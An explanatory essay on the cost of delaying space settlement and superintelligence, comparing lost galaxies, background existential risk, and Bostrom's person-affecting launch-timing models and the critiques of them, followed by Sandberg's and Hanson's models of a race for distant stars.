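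The braking rockets are just as sensitive to the assumptions. The fission-powered probe weighs 31 tonnes if it extracts 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available from its fuel, but more than 3,000 tonnes if it extracts only 50 per cent. There may be better ways to brake, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field. *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe* (Armstrong, 2018) describes another method, in which the craft releases its payload with a light sail and slows it by shining a laser at the sail, so the payload doesn't have to carry its own fuel.

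Gas is a further problem because it hits a fast probe like a beam of protons. Sandberg calculates that at 0.86c the gas between stars would deliver about 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than thirty times the strength of sunlight at Earth. Intergalactic space is much emptier, so probes might need to start from staging posts outside the Milky Way. They would also have to work after travelling for billions of years, and nobody has built a machine that lasts nearly that long.

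Armstrong says the main assumption is that machines on Mercury can build more machines and collectors without outside help. Even an inefficient system will grow quickly if they can, but otherwise taking the planet apart would take far too long. He admits that many people find the 30-gram replicator ridiculous, though he says it isn't clear whether they think it is too heavy or too light.

A civilisation whose probes travelled at a steady 0.1c could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as it could at light speed. Each year of delay would still put about the same share of them out of reach, since Ord finds similar proportions at any speed above 0.02c. Below about 0.002c, the civilisation might never leave the Milky Way, in which case the recession of distant galaxies would not affect what it could reach.

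## How much delay a reduction in existential risk is worth

Each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Someone who holds the total view can use that number to work out how much a delay must reduce existential risk to be worthwhile.

### The basic trade

Let p be the chance that Earth's civilisation eventually settles the universe, and d the delay in years. T is the timescale of loss, the number of years it would take to lose everything if the yearly loss stayed at its present size. If a successful settlement that starts at once is worth 1, then:

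expected value = p × (1 − d/T)

Suppose that a delay raises the chance of settlement from p to q. It pays if q × (1 − d/T) is greater than p, which rearranges to:

(q − p)/q > d/T

A delay is worthwhile roughly when the proportional gain in the chance of settlement exceeds d/T. For small gains, dividing by p or by q gives nearly the same result.

In 2003, Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". He didn't show a calculation and gave only the reason that galaxies last for billions of years. The rule reproduces his figure if T is a billion years and q is close to 1, because the break-even delay is then 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million years. The delay is longer if T is longer or q is lower.

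Ord's figure of one part in five billion gives a T of five billion years. If a delay raised the chance of settlement from 80 to 81 per cent, it would be worth accepting for up to about 62 million years (5 billion × 0.01/0.81). A two-year delay would need a proportional gain of only 2 in 5 billion, which would raise an 80 per cent chance to 80.000000032 per cent.

The answer doesn't depend much on the exact value of T. If humanity were bound to die out on a fixed date a million years from now, T would be about a million years, and the same one-percentage-point reduction in risk would still be worth a delay of 12,000 years.

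### What the waiting years cost

The simple rule assumes that nothing dangerous happens while people wait. If the background risk is m per year, the chance of surviving a delay of d years is e^(−md), so the formula becomes:

expected value = q × e^(−md) × (1 − d/T)

Here q is the chance of settlement if civilisation survives the wait. For short delays, the proportional gain now has to exceed d × (m + 1/T). A background risk of one in a million per year is 5,000 times the yearly loss of galaxies, so it sets the price of waiting almost alone:

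| Background risk per year | Longest delay worth accepting to raise q from 0.80 to 0.81 | Proportional gain needed for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 million years | 4 in 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | 12,400 years | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 years | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15 months | 2% |

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate, based partly on how long other mammal species last, that natural existential risk is below one in 870,000 per year, or roughly one in a million. For present-day risk from human activity, the paper uses 0.1 per cent a year, a figure often quoted from the economist Nicholas Stern. That figure is a rough guess, but if it is anywhere near right, background risk reduces the expected value of the future millions of times more each year than the loss of receding galaxies does.

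Background risk counts against a delay only if the delay makes the dangerous period longer. If better vaccines would end the danger of engineered plagues in 2060 regardless of AI, postponing AI until 2050 would not prolong our exposure to them.

This is consistent with Bostrom's maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", because the maxim also covers the risks of waiting. But to apply it, someone mainly needs to know whether a delay would lower total risk, since the galaxies lost by waiting barely affect the calculation.

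### Risks that come once and risks that build up

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk every day, and it adds up. Surgery carries a much larger risk, but only once. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, if the patient lives that long.

The daily danger in this comparison is a state risk, which grows the longer one remains in a vulnerable condition. The danger of the operation is a transition risk, which comes from making the change. Waiting adds to state risk, so it helps only if it makes the transition safer.

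Bostrom calls a 2021 model by Binder the simplest treatment of this trade-off. According to his summary, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Waiting one more year multiplies the chance of a successful launch by 1 + g, where g is that year's proportional improvement, and the chance of surviving to the launch by about 1 − m, where m is the background hazard. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as g is larger than m. Eventually g falls below m, because there is less and less danger left to remove.

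Suppose, for illustration, that launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that safety work would halve this risk every five years. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, the best wait is about 8 years, by which time the launch risk has fallen to 6.7 per cent. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is 24 years, which raises the overall chance of success from 80 to about 97 per cent.

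Even with no background risk, the loss of galaxies alone would be reason enough to stop waiting after about 135 years. This is consistent with the figure of 62 million years, which is the longest delay worth accepting for a given gain in safety. People who could get nearly all the available safety within a century or two would have no reason to wait that long. Bostrom's 10 million years is likewise a maximum, not advice to wait for millions of years.

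Launching at once can also be the better choice in this model. If the 20 per cent risk fell by only 0.4 per cent of itself each year, from 20 to 19.92 per cent in the first year, a background risk of 0.1 per cent would cancel the benefit of waiting. So even a very high transition risk doesn't justify delay unless people are reducing it fast enough to outweigh the background risk.

AI development can carry state risk and transition risk at the same time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the state risk of operating an AI model of a given ability, which builds up each month, from the transition risk of training a more capable one. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. During a pause in training there is no transition risk, but state risk keeps building up because people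 still use the existing models.

Taking longer can substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. Gan adds the monthly hazards into a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Suppose half of this total is state risk. Taking twice as long, with no improvement in safety, would double that half and raise the chance of catastrophe to 87.5 per cent. The slower path would be safer only if research during the extra time cut the hazards by more than a third.

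It is unclear whether research could do that because, as Gan says, nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A lab could reduce this to 8 per cent by first working only on safety and then following the original development path up to a year late, even if safety research were somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the result illustrates what delay could achieve under favourable conditions but is poor evidence of what it would achieve.

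### Whether faster growth could be safer

If state risk is the main danger, there may be a case for hurrying. Aschenbrenner (2019) made this case in the first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, suggesting that we may be living in a "time of perils", when humanity can already destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. In *Securing posterity*, an essay in Works in Progress, he argues that stopping growth would leave us stuck at this dangerous stage until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster eventually destroyed us.

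The 2024 version, written with the economist Philip Trammell, sets this out more generally. Total risk is the sum, over all levels of technology, of the yearly risk at each level times the years spent there. In the main simulation, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival from today. If it passed through every level twice as fast and nothing else changed, it would spend half as long at each, so that sum would halve and the chance of survival would rise to about 81 per cent.

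As people get richer, they also give up more consumption for safety, because additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Faster growth makes them rich enough to be careful sooner. In the simulation, the yearly existential risk is now 0.1 per cent, rises for about another 25 years and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

The argument needs several conditions to hold:

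- The yearly risk has to fall towards zero, and quickly enough. If it levelled off at 0.1 per cent, a catastrophe would eventually happen at any speed of growth.
- Extra consumption has to lose its value fast enough as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption added the same amount of wellbeing, people in the model would never buy enough safety to make long-term survival possible. Each doubling has to add less than the one before, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence supports.
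- Protection has to speed up along with danger. They give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. With one choice of numbers that fits their example, this takes the chance of survival from about 14 per cent to zero.
- Governments have to set safety policy reasonably well for their level of wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that other researchers, Shulman and Thornley, think present policy falls far short of this.

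Most of the danger also has to be state risk. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, developing each new technology is like a round of Russian roulette. Developing the technologies faster doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping reduces it. If developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them in turn, faster progress could raise the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore call the effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous, but they find that speed helps in more cases when safety policy is good.

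*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a less hopeful case, in which advanced AI does nothing to reduce existential risk and the yearly risk rises with consumption, so faster growth increases the danger. If the value of extra consumption also falls quickly as consumption rises, a planner should accept very little existential risk, no matter how fast AI would make the economy grow. In Aschenbrenner's account, the same assumption about consumption helps to make growth safe.

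The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's earlier model because it tied existential risk to consumption. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology instead, so getting richer gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 model answers him by making risk depend directly on technology. It does answer his objection about consumption, but it has to assume that spending on safety can outpace the dangers of new technology.

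Even if we accept its assumptions, the model gives only a modest reason to hurry. A ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year halt would lower it by about as much. If a ten-year pause raised the chance of a safe transition to superintelligence from 80 to 81 per cent, that proportional gain of 1.25 per cent would slightly outweigh the risk from ten more years at 0.1 per cent a year. A larger improvement, or a shorter pause with the same benefit, would clearly outweigh the added risk.

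In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against the view that permanent stagnation would be safe. It doesn't show that the safest rate is as high as the present one, and the safest rate could differ greatly between vaccines and AI.

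### Bringing the whole future forward

Many people favour faster progress for the simpler reason that it brings better times sooner. As with delay, the value of this depends on whether humanity's end also comes sooner. In Ord's analysis, if the end date is fixed, moving all progress ahead by a year replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final level. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity loses the year at today's level and gains nothing in exchange.

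The gain in the better case is still small compared with the value of survival. If the future lasts a billion years and its final year is about as good as its average year, advancing it by a year adds roughly one part in a billion to its value. This follows the same trade-off rule, with T as the length of the future. Reducing existential risk becomes more valuable the longer the future is, because it protects all of it, whereas the value of a year's advance doesn't grow with the future's length.

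Ord thinks that advancing progress by a year might take something like a year's work by everyone now alive. If the same effort could raise the chance of survival by more than one part in a billion, using it that way would do more good.

A permanent increase in the speed of progress would compare better with reducing existential risk. Suppose that humanity did in 100 years what would otherwise take 101, and kept this up until a fixed end date. If value would otherwise rise steadily from almost nothing, the faster path would make the whole future about 1 per cent better, which is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 0.80 to about 0.81. But if the end also came 1 per cent sooner, the future would lose about 1 per cent of its value instead.

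Ord doubts that anyone can easily bring about such a permanent change, because most discoveries that speed up progress would probably have happened anyway. Farming, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world. Inventing it a century earlier would have advanced history by at most a century and left its later speed unchanged.

A simple advance could still help in one way when the end date moves too. If it let humanity avoid the risk of the year it skipped, humanity would be more likely to reach the rest of the future. Ord notes that Aschenbrenner's model leads to a similar conclusion. Whether a real burst of progress would avoid any risk depends on the source of the risk. There would be one year fewer in which an asteroid could strike, but natural risks are small. The risk from dangerous technologies would remain, because people would still have to invent them, only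 sooner.

### What impatience does to the trade

All the calculations so far give wellbeing the same weight whenever it occurs. Suppose instead that someone discounts it by a share r for each year that it lies in the future, simply because it comes later. The proportional gain that justifies a short delay becomes:

d × (r + m + 1/T)

Raising the chance of settlement from 0.80 to 0.81 would be worth a delay of 62 million years without discounting, but only five months at a discount rate of 3 per cent and with no background risk.

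The formula leaves out the value of life during the wait, which weakens its suggestion that impatience is a reason to hurry. The omission makes little difference when the future lasts billions of years, but it matters a great deal at a discount rate of 3 per cent, because the next fifty years then contain more than three-quarters of the value of any steady stream of wellbeing.

To include it, let life before the launch of superintelligence be worth v₀ per year and life after a successful launch v₁ per year. If background risk is negligible, waiting pays as long as the chance of success q improves each year by a proportion greater than:

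r × (1 − v₀/(q × v₁))

With q at 0.8 and r at 3 per cent, if a launch would make life a thousand times better, waiting is justified only while the chance of success improves by at least about 3 per cent a year. If life would become twice as good, an improvement of 1.1 per cent a year is enough. If life would be no better than before, the required improvement is negative, so waiting is justified even if the chance of success isn't improving.

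Bostrom finds the same reversal in his 2026 paper, which considers only people now alive. Discounting postpones the best launch date if life after launch would be about as good as it is now, but can bring it forward if life would be much better.

Ord rejects discounting later benefits merely because they come later. He accepts that people may not survive to enjoy them, but if an analysis already includes the chance of catastrophe in each year, adding a discount rate for the same danger would count it twice.

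Bostrom was less certain in 2003. He noted in a footnote that utilitarians usually refuse to discount moral goods, but may have to compromise because our actions could conceivably affect infinitely many people, which would make the totals hard to compare. He set the problem aside, and Ord avoids it by considering only futures that eventually end.

Discounting can also hide the problem with speeding up progress. If progress and the end of humanity both come a year earlier, a society that discounts the future may still prefer the faster path, because it enjoys the benefits sooner and gives little weight to the year lost at the end. The Forethought essay describes this as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

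## Why the answer changes if only people now alive count

On the total view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point can justify a delay of millions of years. Nobody now alive would survive such a delay, so someone who counts only existing people has to do a different calculation.

Bostrom discussed this case in section IV of his 2003 paper. People now alive could miss out on a settled universe by dying of old age before the technology arrives or by dying in a catastrophe. A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh these two dangers against each other, so speed counts for more than it does on the total view.

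Delay matters far more if only people now alive count. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. The share of galaxies lost to a year's delay, one part in five billion, is nearly 40 million times smaller.

The 2026 paper works out when launching superintelligence would be best for people now alive, counting longer and better lives as the benefits. It leaves out galaxies because a person could live for a thousand years without leaving the solar system. Bostrom leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may never exist, for later work that he says "might never get done". He has not withdrawn his 2003 argument, and he cites it in a footnote as showing that very long delays can be best from the impersonal perspective.

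### Where the figure of 97 per cent comes from

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people would have an average of 40 years left without it, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He also assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

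If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on stopping ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The calculation does not show that a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable. It leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer, and it values the thousandth year of life as much as the next one. It also considers only the average, so it treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Hardly anyone would accept the latter. A defender could reply that deliberately killing people is worse than allowing a risky technology, even if the expected years of life are equal. But for anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival, risking everyone's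 life is worse, because in the other case the survivors could rebuild.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

In the next model people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the launch risk. Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

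(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19 per cent. The best wait is however long the risk takes to fall that far. These are some of Bostrom's results:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
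| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent. If research removes 1 per cent of that risk in a year, the chance of success rises only from 50 to 50.5 per cent, while 2.5 per cent of people die during that year. If research removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, waiting is well worthwhile, but little risk is left after less than two years. Moderate progress justifies the longest waits, because each year of waiting is still worthwhile and the work takes a long time.

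On the total view, the best wait would be much longer. If launching today carried a 50 per cent risk, progress cut that risk by 10 per cent a year, and the background existential risk were 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait would be about 38 years, by which time the launch risk would be below 1 per cent. If only people now alive count, the best wait would be 9.4 years, when the launch risk would still be 19 per cent.

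The model also overstates the harm of short waits. A constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year does give an average of 40 more years of life, but only about 0.75 per cent of people actually die each year, because so many are young. At the actual rate, the best wait with a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent yearly progress would be around ten years, rather than the eight months in the table.

Better medicine could further reduce the risk of waiting. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer more than most of the factors he models.

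### Impatience, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three complications, one on top of another: a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life after launch that is twice as good as life now, and extra years that matter less the more of them a person already has. The best waits change as follows:

| What the model includes | 50% risk, 1% yearly progress | 50% risk, 10% yearly progress | 20% risk, 10% yearly progress |
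|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | Launch now | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| Discounting as well | 29 years | 11.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Better life as well | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Diminishing value as well | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 1.1 years |

Discounting favours waiting at first because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future and so count for little, while the danger of dying at launch is close. A better life after launch favours an earlier date, but only up to a point, because making success more valuable also gives more reason to improve the chance of success. With 10 per cent yearly progress and a 3 per cent discount rate, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above 34 per cent, however good life would become.

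Bostrom accounts for the diminishing value of extra years by raising the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Applying this directly to the simplest model makes a life 35 times as long only about 14 times as valuable, and lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97 to 93 per cent. This is a large extrapolation, because nobody has ever chosen between lives of 40 and 1,400 years. Someone whose interest in extra years fades faster would accept much less risk.

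Even with all three complications, the risks at the best launch dates remain high. In the table's cases where the risk starts at 50 per cent, everyone would still face a 48 per cent chance of death if yearly progress were 1 per cent, and a 21 per cent chance if it were 10 per cent.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom separates the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from any pause between then and its full deployment, because safety research may speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. He uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" without sharply distinguishing them. Before AGI, researchers can study only its predecessors. Afterwards, they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Any speedup lasts until they have solved the easier problems.

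In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. A launch risk of 50 per cent today would be 39 per cent when AGI arrived. Research would then remove risk at 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the following year, bringing it down to 20 per cent. After that, progress would fall back to 5 per cent a year, and further waiting wouldn't be worth the deaths. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years.

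If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best plan in this scenario would be to build it at once and still pause for 1.3 years, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years sooner, at a risk of 26 per cent.

The advice depends on the pause happening. By the paper's measure of value, rushing to AGI in this scenario improves the outcome by about 3 per cent if the pause follows. If there is no pause, people launch at a 50 per cent risk when they could have launched at 39 per cent, and the outcome is about 15 per cent worse. Assuming the pause is equally likely whether or not people rush, rushing gives a better expected outcome only if the chance of a pause is above roughly 78 per cent. The model also assumes that the burst of safety progress is just as large after a rushed approach as after five years of preparation.

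A pause of more than a year may be hard to arrange. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that present leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might push the work into the military or become permanent. A global ban would leave fewer places to evade it, but enforcing it might require dangerous powers. He also suggests a more limited pause, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

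He lists many other ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. If computer hardware kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

Safety tests could help decide when a pause should end. In the scenario with AGI five years away, Bostrom finds that periodic tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

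### Old and young

The best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old may not live to see a later launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for better odds. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom argues that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off, should therefore usually want an earlier launch.

The argument reverses if a life is more or less complete at about 70. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, and the young would risk losing the years that matter most. Bostrom thinks this view appeals to people because old age now often brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value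 their lives even when they are ill, but much weaker evidence about the value of a seven-hundredth year.

### Consent and unequal gains

A surgical patient decides for herself, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

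The sick people who would die during a pause have not agreed to it either, so delay needs a justification too. That is a reason to ask people what they want, but it does not give anyone the right to launch without asking.

The gains might also be very unequal. The simplest model gives everyone 1,400 years. If only a tenth of people received the treatment and the rest lived as long as they would have anyway, the average would be 176 years and the acceptable risk would still be 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra years. Bostrom discusses how the best date varies with age and wealth, but treats which people and countries would benefit most as outside the paper's scope.

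A LessWrong post, *nick bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, says that one of the paper's biggest weaknesses is leaving out outcomes that could be worse than death, such as permanent, total victory for one's political enemies. In the paper's models, people lose only their remaining years if a launch fails, so a real chance of lasting oppression would be a further reason to wait.

### What people want for their children and for humanity

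People also care about others. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one so that she benefits. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

His comparison includes only people already alive, so, as Häggström points out, it leaves out his own concern for future generations. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but anyone who claims to act in people's interests should want to know whether he is right.

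A defender of the person-affecting view can answer that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, so this view may be closer than the total view to how societies choose. But people can care less about the future than about the present without being indifferent to extinction, and modest concern for the future is enough to change the answer. With a 50 per cent risk today and 10 per cent yearly progress, waiting about 20 years instead of 9.4 would shorten the expected lifespan of people now alive by a tenth. It would also cut the risk of extinction at launch from 19 to 6 per cent, and many parents would probably accept that trade.

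### Whether the paper is a case for acceleration

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions by saying they only follow from the view he chose to examine. Häggström says the thought of policymakers using the paper gives him nightmares.

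It is reasonable to work out what one moral view implies, and people who doubt that view may still give it some weight. But the disclaimer is less convincing for "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which Bostrom offers as a possible practical upshot and includes in the abstract. A reader could easily take it as all-things-considered advice, even though it takes no account of future generations.

The simplest results are also the easiest to repeat. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a magazine summary, reports both the 97 per cent figure and the modest delays. The LessWrong post predicts that promising medical results from AI could start a public debate about rushing to superintelligence for health reasons, and that older politicians would have a personal reason to favour rushing.

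## Who wins a race for distant stars, and what the race wastes

Most of the calculations so far treat humanity as a single decision-maker that can leave for other galaxies whenever it is ready. But if two groups want the same stars, each has to worry that the other will get there first. In 2018, Sandberg considered two groups that start from the same place and each try to claim as much of the universe as possible.

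He assumes that both groups are technologically mature, so they have equally good machines and differ only in how much mass they control. They can turn mass into energy without losses and aim accurately at very distant targets, but nothing can travel faster than light.

He also assumes that nobody can take a claim by force. A defender who can turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources before an invader captured them, so the invader would spend resources on the attack and gain nothing. This threat works only against invaders who want the resources. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) describe a civilisation that wants to reduce suffering and meets another that plans to create a great deal of it. The first would be glad to see the second's resources destroyed.

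### How mass sets speed

Suppose a group controls a mass R, makes a fraction f of it into probes and uses the rest as fuel. The fuel supplies an energy of (1 − f)Rc². Accelerating the probes takes (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is the ratio of a moving object's total energy to its energy at rest. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f, which corresponds to a speed of:

v = c × √(1 − f²)

| Share of mass made into probes | Speed |
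|---|---|
| 90% | 0.44c |
| 50% | 0.87c |
| 10% | 0.995c |
| 1% | 0.99995c |

Extra speed takes much more energy near the speed of light. Cutting the share of resources made into probes from 10 to 1 per cent leaves a tenth as many probes, and they travel only about half a per cent faster.

Each probe must also carry fuel for braking. Even with a perfect engine that turned all its fuel into light, a probe would have to weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload to stop from 0.87c, and about 20 times as much to stop from 0.995c.

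### Why the richer group usually wins

Suppose the richer group has 80 units of mass and the poorer group has 20. Each turns 10 units into identical probes and sends them to the same targets. The poorer group's probes travel at 0.87c and the richer group's at 0.992c, so the richer group reaches every target first.

The poorer group could try sending fewer, faster probes. If it made only one unit into probes, aimed them at a tenth of the targets and used the other 19 units as fuel, they would travel at 0.9987c and win those targets. But if the richer group could see the plan, it could use 21 units on the same tenth and win there too. It would still have 59 units for the other targets, which the poorer group would have abandoned.

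Secrecy therefore helps the poorer group. In this example, if the richer group spread its mass evenly over all the targets, the poorer group could win just under a quarter of them by hiding its choices. The richer group could make this harder by varying its speeds unpredictably. Sandberg concludes that hidden information and randomised plans would be important in such a race.

Extra fuel stops helping once the probes reach the speed at which dust and radiation would destroy them. If both groups can reach that limit, the result depends on whose probes happen to survive. Sandberg compares the probes to lottery tickets, where the ratio of the two groups' resources sets the chance of winning. In the example, the richer group would have four-to-one odds in its favour. It could also secure the safest targets and leave its rival to gamble on the rest. Either group might then launch probes that would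 probably fail, because even a small chance of gaining a galaxy is worth a great deal.

### Gathering nearby resources first

A poorer group can also win the race to a distant target by getting richer before it sets out. In Sandberg's example, the target is 200 light years away. The leader has 80 per cent of the solar system's resources, travels at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 0.55c and would arrive after 361 years if it set out immediately.

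Suppose the rival instead spreads to nearby stars first, in a region with 0.004 solar systems' worth of material per cubic light year. After about 12 years, it would control all the material within roughly 6.6 light years, or about five solar systems' worth. It could then launch at about 0.986c and reach the target 214 years after the race began, 26 years before the leader. To arrive first, the rival would have to gather material for at least 7 years to gain enough extra speed, but for no more than 40, since the final journey takes at least 200 years.

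The example ignores the time needed to turn a newly settled system into a launch site. Armstrong and Sandberg put this at about 40 years in their earlier work, which would erase the rival's advantage. Over longer distances, the delay would hardly matter. To reach a target 2 million light years away, the leader would take about 2.4 million years at 0.83c, while the rival would take just over 2 million at 0.986c.

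The leader loses in this example only because it makes the mistake of launching for the distant target without first using its faster probes to claim the nearby systems. So even when nobody expects a fight, the contest for distant galaxies may depend on who controls the solar system and the nearest stars.

### How rivalry weakens the case for waiting

A civilisation without rivals loses about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies by waiting a year, but a group in a race could lose far more. If both sides can already travel at the speed limit, a later probe can never overtake an earlier one, so the group that leaves first gets every target its probes survive to reach. According to Sandberg, even a head start with slower probes can be decisive if it lets a group settle galaxies that will be out of reach by the time its rival sets out.

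A group can still gain by waiting while ships are improving. Suppose one group leaves now at 0.8c, while another spends a century developing a ship that travels at 0.81c. The second ship overtakes the first about 6,500 light years out, so the second group reaches the distant galaxies first. But the first group claims many millions of stars before that point, and it can use those stars' resources to launch faster ships.

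Sandberg thinks rational rivals might all wait for technological maturity, but the richer group would then win. The poorer group therefore has a motive to leave early and in secret, which gives the richer group a reason to watch for launches and perhaps to leave early too. Unless they agree beforehand how to divide the stars, both may hurry even if both would prefer to wait.

If two competing groups would use the stars equally well, then on the total view it makes no difference who gets them, so losing the race is not in itself astronomical waste. Humanity as a whole would still lose one part in five billion for each year of delay, even if one group lost everything it had hoped to claim. Someone who is loyal to one side, or who believes the other side would use the stars badly, has a much stronger reason to hurry than Bostrom's argument provides.

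### Whether the race burns up the prize

A race can also destroy value if the competitors use up the resources they are competing for. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes how this might happen among settlers who hop from star to star, building up resources at each stop and then sending out more probes. He calls the stars oases and the probes seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives first.

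Settlers differ in how they travel and what they value. After many generations, only the descendants of those who moved fastest are at the front. Settlers who stopped to build comfortable societies have fallen behind, so selection at the front favours spending everything on expansion. A few determined expanders would be enough to produce this future, even if most people did not want it, provided that their descendants kept the same priorities.

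To work out how much the front-runners would spend, Hanson calculates how many new oases each settled oasis leads to:

successful seeds per oasis = resources ÷ (cost of each seed × number launched for each one that survives)

At the front, this number must average one. If it were higher, some settlers could give up part of the surplus to go faster, by launching sooner or sending seeds further, and pull ahead of the rest. Competition continues until no surplus remains, so an oasis might build a trillion seeds and lose all but one.

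Settlers would also devote a lot of resources to making tougher seeds. If seeds face a constant risk per light year, halving that risk would raise a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million. A tougher seed would therefore be worth up to a million times the resources spent on an ordinary one. Settlers could use up large amounts of resources on shielding that would be pointless if nobody were racing.

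Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. Settlers would use whatever supports fast growth and leave the rest, perhaps including most starlight, because collecting it would take too long. He also considers slower waves of settlers with different priorities, who might later use what the first wave left behind.

Hanson returned to the subject in a plainer essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), where he presents the scenario as a forecast rather than a warning. His claim is modest, since he estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

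The 2008 essay also argues that rules against racing would have to be in place before economic growth and invention slow down. While the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who breaks the rules. After the slowdown, settlers who have left fast enough are practically beyond punishment.

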